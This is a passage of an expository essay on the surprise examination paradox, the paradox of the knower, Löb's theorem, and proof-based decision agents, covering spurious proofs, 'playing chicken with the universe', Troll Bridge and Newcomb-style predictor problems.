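One common explanation starts on Thursday evening, when there has been no exam yet. The announcement now means "There will be an exam tomorrow, but you don't know that." This can be true, but the students can't know it, much as Nina can't correctly believe the sentence about herself. So even if they knew on Monday that the announcement was true, they may not know it on Thursday, although they haven't forgotten anything. This differs from the database case, where waiting makes a truth available. The argument for excluding Friday depends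 on the students still knowing on Thursday that the announcement is true.

The puzzle doesn't depend on the students' assumptions about memory or about what they will know later in the week, because Roy Sorensen devised a version in which no time passes. Five students stand in a line, and each can see the backs of everyone in front. The teacher has put a gold star on one student's back and silver stars on the others, and announces that whoever has the gold star won't know it until the line breaks up. The student at the back can't have it, because they would see four silver stars and know it. The next student can then rule themselves out too, and so on down the line. The puzzle only needs people who can see more and more of the evidence, and having them wait through the week is one way to arrange that.

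A teacher can set a surprise exam without paradox by choosing the day at random, as long as the students accept that the surprise isn't guaranteed. Chow describes Karl Narveson's unpublished idea of measuring surprise by how improbable the students thought an exam was on the day it happened. To maximize the average surprise, the teacher should choose Monday to Thursday with probabilities of about 16, 17, 17 and 18 percent, and Friday with about 32 percent. A Friday exam wouldn't surprise the students, but the chance of one makes them less sure of an exam on each earlier day.

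### An announcement about proofs

Another approach is to replace "the students don't know" with "the students can't prove". If their proof may use only the fact that there will be an exam, they can exclude Friday but not Thursday. To exclude earlier days too, they have to use the whole announcement, including the part about what they can't prove, and the announcement then refers to itself.

In 1964 Frederic Fitch showed, using Gödel's technique, that this kind of self-reference is legitimate. For a two-day week, his version of the announcement, *A*, is true if exactly one of the following holds:

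- The exam is on day one, and nobody can prove "If *A*, the exam is on day one".
- The exam is on day two, and nobody can prove "If *A*, and there is no exam on day one, the exam is on day two".

The students can now turn their argument into a proof. If *A* is true and there is no exam on day one, they can prove from the definition of *A* that the exam is on day two. But the day-two option requires that nobody can prove this, so that option fails. If *A* is true, the exam is therefore on day one. They have now proved this as well, so the day-one option also fails, and *A* is false.

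*G* is true but has no proof in *S*, whereas *A* is false, and the students can prove that it is false. Critics objected that the teacher's announcement can't be a contradiction, because it seems to come true on Wednesday. Chow replies that the students misread the announcement. Their proof requires it to mean *A*, but the teacher presumably meant something else. The exam does surprise them psychologically, but a promise of that kind of surprise isn't enough for their proof.

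David Kaplan and Richard Montague turned the puzzle into a more general result in 1960, the paradox of the knower. It starts from three principles about knowledge:

- Whatever you know is true.
- You know that whatever you know is true.
- You know whatever you can prove from something you know.

Let *N* be the sentence "You know that *N* is false". Suppose *N* is true. Then you know that *N* is false, and whatever you know is true, so *N* is false. So *N* can't be true. You have just proved this from a principle you know, so you know that *N* is false. But then *N* is true, which is a contradiction.

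Nobody knows everything they can prove, but as Chow points out, the paradox only requires people to know the conclusion of one short proof, which you read in the previous paragraph.

A standard response is to treat knowledge as an operator rather than a predicate. Grim (1993) calls this "the current wisdom" in *Operators in the paradox of the knower*. A predicate applies to the name or code number of a sentence, as in "You know sentence 2430", while an operator goes directly in front of the sentence itself, as in "You know that 0 = 0". Gödel's technique for constructing sentences like *N* works through code numbers, so it doesn't apply to a language that has only the operator. However, general statements such as "Whatever you know is true" are harder to express in such a language.

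### Consistency and the last day of the week

If we replace knowledge with proof in a sound system *S*, two of the three principles still hold. Whatever *S* proves is true, and *S* proves whatever follows from its theorems. So *S* can't prove that everything it proves is true, because the paradox would then make *S* inconsistent.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent *S* can't prove that it is consistent, meaning that it doesn't prove 0 = 1. Gödel's own argument is that *S* proves "If *S* is consistent, then *G*", so if *S* also proved its own consistency, it would prove *G*.

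*The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Kritchman and Raz, 2010) gives a proof that uses the students' argument instead. The proof depends on the *complexity* of a number, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Gregory Chaitin had shown that for every consistent *S* with enough arithmetic, there is some length *L* such that *S* can't prove, for any specific number, that its complexity is above *L*. Otherwise a program shorter than *L* bits could search through the proofs in *S* and print the first number that *S* proves to be this complex. The number's complexity would then be below *L*, contradicting what *S* proved.

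Call a number complex if its complexity is above *L*, and simple otherwise. Kritchman and Raz consider the numbers from 0 to 2^(*L*+1). There are more of these than there are programs of at most *L* bits, so at least one of them is complex. (If *L* were 9, there would be 1,025 numbers and at most 1,024 programs.) Let *m* be the number of complex ones, which corresponds to the day of the exam.

1. Suppose *m* is 1. *S* can prove that each of the other numbers is simple by running a short program that prints it. Since *S* also proves that at least one number is complex, it can identify the remaining number as complex by elimination.
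2. By Chaitin's theorem, a consistent *S* can't prove that any number is complex. So if *S* is consistent, *m* is at least 2.
3. *S* can carry out this reasoning itself. If it could also prove that it was consistent, it would prove that *m* is at least 2.
4. It could then rule out 2 in the same way, then 3, and so on, until it had proved that there were more complex numbers than numbers on the list.

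That would be a contradiction, so a consistent *S* can't prove its own consistency.

Kritchman and Raz apply the theorem to the classroom. They count the students as knowing the day of the exam only if they can prove that it is on that day and can't prove the same of any other day. Students who could prove both that it is on Wednesday and that it is on Thursday wouldn't know that it is on Wednesday. The students can exclude Friday only by assuming that the announcement and their mathematics are consistent together. To exclude Thursday, they would have to prove this consistency, and by the second theorem they can't. On this account, the teacher can hold the exam on any day except Friday.

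Chow thinks it is a mistake to look for *the* solution when several precise versions capture the puzzle reasonably well, and Kritchman and Raz's solution is best read as solving one of them. It explains why the students have no proof, but real students rarely worry whether mathematics is consistent. The students might try to continue by adding to the announcement the assumption that their premises are consistent. They would then need to assume that the larger set of premises is consistent too, and if it is, it can't prove its own consistency either.

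## Agents that prove theorems about their own actions

In the surprise exam paradox, the students can't work out the day of the exam because they can't prove that their own premises are consistent. A program that makes decisions by proving theorems similarly needs to be unable to prove what it will do. Otherwise, it could also prove nonsense about what would happen if it did something else.

A *proof-based agent* is a program that has a complete copy of its own code and of the code of the world around it. For each act *a*, it searches a formal system *S* for a proof of a statement of the form "If I do *a*, I get *u*", where "I" stands for the agent's own code and *u* is a payoff. It then does the act with the highest payoff it has found. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gave such an agent an oracle that reports whether *S* proves a given statement, so that no search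 runs forever. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 and which evaluates a policy by supposing that the agent's algorithm follows it.)

*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why choosing is hard for an agent inside the world. Someone playing a video game can treat the game as a function from button presses to results and pick the press with the best result. An embedded agent has no such function, because its world includes the agent itself and the one action it actually takes. It could use proofs about its own code instead. These proofs also cover any copies of the agent, and any predictor that runs its code, even if nobody tells the agent where they are.

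### Five dollars or ten

Suppose the agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and wants only money. *S* can prove "If I take the ten, I get $10" from the rules of the game. But in ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. If the agent takes the five, then "If I take the ten, I get nothing" is also true. An agent that finds a proof of this statement first will take the five, which makes the statement true.

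This would be a harmless curiosity if no such proof existed. Löb's theorem, which settled Henkin's question about the sentence that is true if and only if *S* proves it, shows how one can. In general form it says:

If *S* proves "If *S* proves *P*, then *P*", then *S* proves *P*.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose *S* proves "If *S* proves *P*, then *P*", and add not-*P* to *S* as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that *S* doesn't prove *P*. This is equivalent to the enlarged system being consistent, since adding not-*P* causes a contradiction only if *S* already proves *P*. So the enlarged system proves its own consistency and must therefore be inconsistent, which means that *S* proves *P*.

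*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies agents that go through a list of possible payoffs for each act and record the first one that *S* proves the act would yield. Suppose the agent's list for taking the ten begins with $0, and its list for taking the five begins with $5.

1. Suppose *S* proves "I don't take the ten".
2. Then *S* also proves "If I take the ten, I get $0", because anything follows from a false condition. As $0 is first on the list, the agent records it for the ten.
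3. For the five it records $5, which *S* proves from the rules of the game.
4. The agent therefore takes the five.

So if *S* proves that the agent doesn't take the ten, the agent doesn't take it. *S* can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that the agent doesn't take the ten. The agent then records $0 for the ten and takes the five, even though every theorem it relied on is true.

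*Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't help, because the agent never tries the ten and so never gets evidence against the theorem. An agent that uses probabilities has a related problem. If it is certain that it won't take the ten, it has to divide by zero to calculate its expected payoff given that it does.

The result depends on the order of the search. Benson-Tilsen points out that the argument can't always work, because it would then also prove that the agent takes the ten, and *S* would be inconsistent. The agent needs enough information about its own search to establish that it would find the proof about $0 before any rival proof.

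*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) shows that an agent can be misled by a spurious proof even if it looks at short proofs first. That precaution seems sensible because, in the simple case, "If I take the ten, I get $10" has a very short proof. But if the world does a long calculation before paying out the $10, the proof has to include that calculation. The spurious proof can skip it, because it depends only on the agent not taking the ten. If the calculation ends in a payout of $0 instead, the agent may correctly take the five, but for the spurious reason.

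The same post describes an agent that accepts valid proofs from a separate search program. That program searches only for a proof that the five is best, and by Löb's theorem it finds one. Checking that a proof is valid therefore doesn't protect the agent, because a valid proof can lead the agent to a bad choice.

Adding some uncertainty often doesn't help either. *Embedded Agency* imagines an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would probably do other harmful things, so it expects going right to turn out badly. If this is its only reason for going left, it has no information about where the right path leads.

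### Playing chicken

Vladimir Nesov's remedy adds one rule at the start of the program. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks for each act whether *S* proves that the agent won't do it. If so, the agent does that act at once. Decision theorists call this "playing chicken with the universe".

The first case is an ordinary program that checks all proofs up to a million symbols long. If it found a proof of "I don't take the ten", it would take the ten. That action would be the result of a finite calculation, which can be checked step by step in *S*, so *S* would also prove "I take the ten" and be inconsistent. A consistent *S* therefore has no proof that short that the agent won't take the ten, or that it won't take the five.

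*S* does have longer proofs about the choice. Once the agent has stopped, we can write out its whole calculation as a proof in *S* of which bill it took. The agent resembles sentence *B*, which has a proof in *S* but no short one. Nesov (2012) writes in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* that, without an oracle, the best we can hope for is that the agent doesn't find such a proof before it decides.

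Slepnev's agent has the oracle, so the rule covers proofs of every length, but the argument now needs more than the consistency of *S*. His post first said that triggering the rule would make *S* inconsistent, and he changed this to "unsound" after a reader corrected him. Readers then worked out what follows if *S* is assumed only to be consistent. Suppose the agent checks the five first.

- If *S* proves "I don't take the five", the agent takes it. *S* can verify that its own proof triggers the rule, so *S* also proves that the agent takes the five, and is inconsistent.
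- If *S* proves "I don't take the ten", the agent takes the ten only if *S* has no proof about the five. A consistent *S* can't verify that it lacks a proof. It concludes instead that the agent takes the five, which could only happen if *S* had proved the opposite. So *S* proves that it is itself inconsistent. If it is in fact consistent, it has proved something false but hasn't contradicted itself.

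Gödel had to close the same gap in the second half of his first theorem. If *S* is sound, neither case can arise.

The agent is thus a counterpredictive device, with its own theorems as the predictions. The red and green box keeps proving its predictor wrong, but a sound *S* never proves a theorem that would trigger the agent's rule. *S* can avoid error because it doesn't have to predict the choice. If it had to prove either "I take the ten" or "I don't take the ten" before the agent chose, it would be in the same position as the database at noon.

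The rule lets the agent compare its options by their true payoffs. Suppose *S* proved both "If I take the ten, I get $10" and "If I take the ten, I get $0". Then *S* would also prove that the agent doesn't take the ten, which would trigger the rule, so a sound *S* doesn't prove both. It proves the first from the rules of the game, so $10 is the only payoff the agent finds for the ten. Similarly, the agent finds only $5 for the five, so it takes the ten.

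Slepnev applies this to Newcomb's problem. The first box holds $1,000, and the second holds $1,000,000 if a predictor that runs the agent's code finds that the agent will take only that box. *S* proves, without any analysis of how the agent decides, that taking only the second box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, so the agent takes only the second box.

*S* therefore must not prove what the agent will do, but it can still prove what would follow from each act. Nesov thinks this combination matters for other events too. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players can each prove "If I cooperate, so will the other" without being able to prove that either will cooperate. He suggests in a comment that an agent may control exactly those events that it can't predict outright but can predict given its own choice. The proof-based agent also satisfies the weak thesis in the philosophers'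 dispute over deliberation, that someone who is choosing can't be certain she won't take a given option. It does so because of how the programmer wrote its code.

An observer with a stronger theory can still predict the choice. Standard set theory (ZFC) proves that the standard axioms of arithmetic are sound. If *S* consists of those axioms, ZFC can prove that the rule never takes effect and that the agent takes the ten. An observer limited to *S* can't prove this, just as *S* can't prove *G*. If the agent has a million-symbol limit, however, an observer using *S* can predict its choice as long as the observer may use longer proofs.

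### Is the rule necessary?

Benson-Tilsen's main theorem is that, for his class of agents, nothing other than playing chicken works. He still calls the rule "not wholly satisfactory" because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and he asks whether such an agent would delete the rule from its code if it could.

He shows that the agent's record for each act is always either the true payoff or the first payoff on that act's list. A false record can appear only if *S* proves that the agent won't do the act, since every statement about the act's payoff then follows and the agent records the first one on the list. The programmer can therefore choose what a false record would be. If every list begins with the highest payoff imaginable, a proof that the agent won't take the ten leads it to record that payoff for the ten, and so to take it. This is another form of playing chicken. If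 some list begins with a lower figure, such as the $0 for the ten, the agent misses the best act for some sets of payoffs.

The theorem assumes that the payoff depends only on what the agent does, and that *S* can prove the true payoff of each act. It also covers only agents that treat "If I do *a*, I get *u*" as an ordinary logical implication. We could see the theorem as a reason to look for a better interpretation of such "if" statements.

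*Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* argues that the rule doesn't cover the cases it should. Imagine an agent that always pictures the number it is about to choose, and no other. From a scan of its brain, we might prove that it will picture a 5 without first proving anything about its choice. We can also prove that if it takes the ten, it pictures a 10. Taking the ten would then imply a contradiction, and a contradiction implies any payoff, even though nobody has proved which bill the agent takes.

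This doesn't work against an agent with an oracle. If *S* proves that the agent pictures only a 5, and that taking the ten would mean picturing a 10, then *S* proves in one more step that the agent doesn't take the ten. The rule checks for every theorem of that form, however *S* arrives at it, so a sound *S* can't prove what the agent will picture either. But if proof length is limited, the extra step could make the proof slightly too long for the search to find.

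The post's stronger objection is that the rule excludes one bad kind of "if" without specifying a good one. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* argues that an agent whose act follows from its code has to reason about counterpossibles, or logically impossible suppositions. If the code makes the agent take the ten, supposing that it took the five is like supposing that 7 were even. The paper discusses two methods, one of which is proof search. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* notes that defenders of functional decision theory, a later relative of UDT, admit they lack a full account of such suppositions.

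### Limited searches

Without an oracle, the programmer has to limit the length of the proofs the rule checks. Nesov bases this limit on the length of the proofs the agent is meant to find. Suppose "If I take the ten, I get $10" and the matching statement about the five both have proofs of at most *L* symbols. If a rival statement such as "If I take the ten, I get $0" also had a proof that short, the two proofs about the ten could be combined to prove "I don't take the ten" in slightly more than 2*L* symbols. To catch this, the rule only has to check proofs up to a little over 2*L* symbols long. If *S* is sound, no rival statement then has a proof of *L* symbols or fewer, so the agent finds the intended proofs first.

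The weakness is that someone has to know *L* in advance. A reader of Nesov's post also objected that changing the search limit changes the agent's code, which might lengthen the proofs about the agent and so change *L*. Nesov agreed that this could happen, but it doesn't in Newcomb's problem, because the honest proofs there don't depend on how the agent reaches its decision.

*A model of UDT without proof limits* discusses an agent that doesn't need the proof limit *L*. It takes the first proof it finds about what an action would yield, then plays chicken against any proof that might compete with that one. The search has to go well beyond the length of the first proof. If it stopped one symbol past that length, a rival proof ten symbols longer could survive, and nobody could say why the shorter one was more natural.

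### Troll Bridge

A sound *S* never triggers the rule, so the agent would take the five only if *S* had proved that it wouldn't, which would make *S* unsound. So when the agent supposes that it does something it won't in fact do, it is supposing that its own proof system is unsound. This doesn't change the value of a $5 bill, but it matters a great deal if the payoff depends on the mathematics.

*Troll Bridge* presents such a case, based on results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or wade through a stream. Wading yields 0. Crossing yields 10 unless *S* is inconsistent, in which case a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In a slightly simplified version, the agent crosses only if *S* proves that crossing yields 10.

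1. Suppose *S* proves "If I cross, I get −10", and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. It must have crossed because *S* also proves "If I cross, I get 10". From the two statements, *S* proves that the agent doesn't cross.
3. But *S* can verify that a proof of the second statement exists and makes the agent cross, so *S* also proves that the agent crosses. *S* is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
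4. So if *S* proves that crossing pays −10, crossing does pay −10. *S* can carry out this whole argument, and by Löb's theorem it proves that crossing pays −10.

The agent wades through the stream, even though *S* is consistent and the troll would have left the bridge alone.

An agent that acts only on proofs understandably stays off the bridge, because *S* can't prove its own consistency and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But its certainty that the bridge would explode is strange. Giving the agent probabilities doesn't lead it to estimate a small risk and cross. Suppose the agent is certain of everything *S* proves, crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0 (the chicken rule again), and otherwise does whatever has the higher expected payoff. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

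Suppose *S* proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses. It can't have crossed for the expected payoff, since wading is worth more. So it crossed because of the chicken rule, and the bridge blows up. By Löb's theorem, *S* does prove that crossing yields −10. The agent stays off the bridge even if the explosion would take away only a millionth of a point, because it never weighs the risk against the 10 points it could gain.

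One reader thought the reasoning was perfectly sane. The reader argued that an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is safe, and therefore proved its own consistency. That means it is inconsistent, so it had better not cross. The reply compares this to chess, where a player has to work out what a move leads to before deciding whether it is mad. If she starts by thinking "I would have to be mad to play that, so I would probably play the rest of the game badly too", she may reject a good move only because she has always rejected it.

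I don't think the reader's argument is a full defence of the agent, but it shows that the purely logical version is less absurd than it looks.

The probabilistic version is harder to justify, because that agent gives up 10 points to avoid a loss it has no good reason to expect.

Crossing at random occasionally, to learn from experience, doesn't solve the problem if the troll also blows up the bridge on random crossings. *Troll Bridge* reports, without giving the proof, that an agent based on logical induction may cross safely many times, then find the argument from Löb's theorem and never cross again. A simple learning program that does no logical reasoning will keep crossing if it starts out expecting the bridge to be safe.

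The case doesn't contradict Benson-Tilsen's theorem. In the purely logical version, *S* can't prove the true payoff of crossing, and in the version with probabilities, the payoff depends partly on why the agent crosses. Few real decisions are like this. But the case shows that not knowing its own choice isn't enough to make an agent reason well about its options. Playing chicken blocks the spurious proofs about the $10 bill, but the troll's use of the same rule creates a new spurious proof.

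### An agent that can outcompute its predictor

In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs the agent's code. Gary Drescher raised a harder case, known as "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction itself. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* models this case by giving one side the axioms of ZFC but a limit on proof length, and the other side the weaker standard axioms of arithmetic but no limit.

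| Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| all proofs in arithmetic | ZFC proofs up to a limit | one box | $1,000,000 |
| ZFC proofs up to a limit | all proofs in arithmetic | both boxes | $1,000 |

In the top row, the agent can't carry out the predictor's unlimited search, but it can rely on the result. ZFC proves that arithmetic is sound, and therefore that the predictor will expect one box only if the agent takes one box. Conversely, the agent's search is finite, so if it takes one box, arithmetic can prove that it does. The agent concludes that taking one box pays $1,000,000.

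In the bottom row, the predictor's search is finite, so the agent can follow it to the end and find out whether the $1,000,000 is there. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. The predictor proves that the agent will reason this way and leaves the box empty, so the agent ends up worse off than it would have been with less computing power.

A reader of the post suggested that taking both boxes may be right here, since the agent's axioms don't prove that the predictor's are consistent. That would excuse some doubt about the predictor, but the agent has none. It proves that taking one box pays nothing, much as the other agent proved that the $10 bill was worthless.

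Nesov proposed that the agent also play chicken against the prediction. If it proves early on that the predictor expects one box, it takes both. If its proof system is sound, it then can't find such a proof early on, so it has to decide without knowing what is in the box, and it may be simple enough for the predictor to predict. Nesov only sketched the idea and listed proving that it works as an open problem. Wei Dai asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way, and Nesov replied that perhaps it should do so with all sorts of facts, as long as it can still predict them given its own choice.

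### Deciding by predicting

All these agents avoid predicting their own choice, but *On decision-prediction fixed points* proposes that an agent should predict it. If an agent models its own thinking well enough, the model eventually includes the decision, so predicting the act and deciding on it become the same thing. There can be several fixed points, meaning predictions that the agent would then fulfil. For example, people who think they are competent may practise more and become competent, while people who think they are hopeless may give up and stay hopeless. The post concludes that the agent's real decision is which fixed point to choose, and that it should pick the most effective one.

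This is close to Velleman's and Ismael's view of decisions as self-confirming, but Löb's theorem makes that view hard to apply to a proof-based agent. Velleman's customer may believe either that she will order tea or that she will order coffee. But if *S* proves "If *S* proves that I take the five, I take the five", then *S* proves that the agent takes the five, so the agent has no such freedom. If *S* proved the same about the ten, it would prove that the agent takes both bills, and would be inconsistent. The post acknowledges that such beliefs could become spurious or contradictory. It suggests that an agent based on logical induction would reach them only eventually and could choose among them in the meantime.

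To choose the most effective fixed point, an agent also has to compare what each would lead to. The agent that takes the $5 bill has reached a fixed point, since it proves that it will take the $5 and then does. To see that the $10 bill would be better, it has to work out what would happen if it took the $10, which is the problem it started with.

The post also claims that weakness of will would disappear in anyone who predicted themselves well enough. A reader objected that a person can know exactly what they will do and still wish they would do something else. Professor Procrastinate, for example, correctly predicts that he won't write the review.

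Another reader pointed out that someone who knows which move a chess program will make can still ask what would happen if it made a different one. The author replied that this requires some uncertainty, because for a reasoner who knew every logical fact, supposing a different move would imply a contradiction. That is true of agents that treat "if" as logical implication, and it is why they need to play chicken. People seem to manage without playing chicken. The person in Hieronymi's example who is sure of deciding to adopt a child can still think sensibly about life without one.
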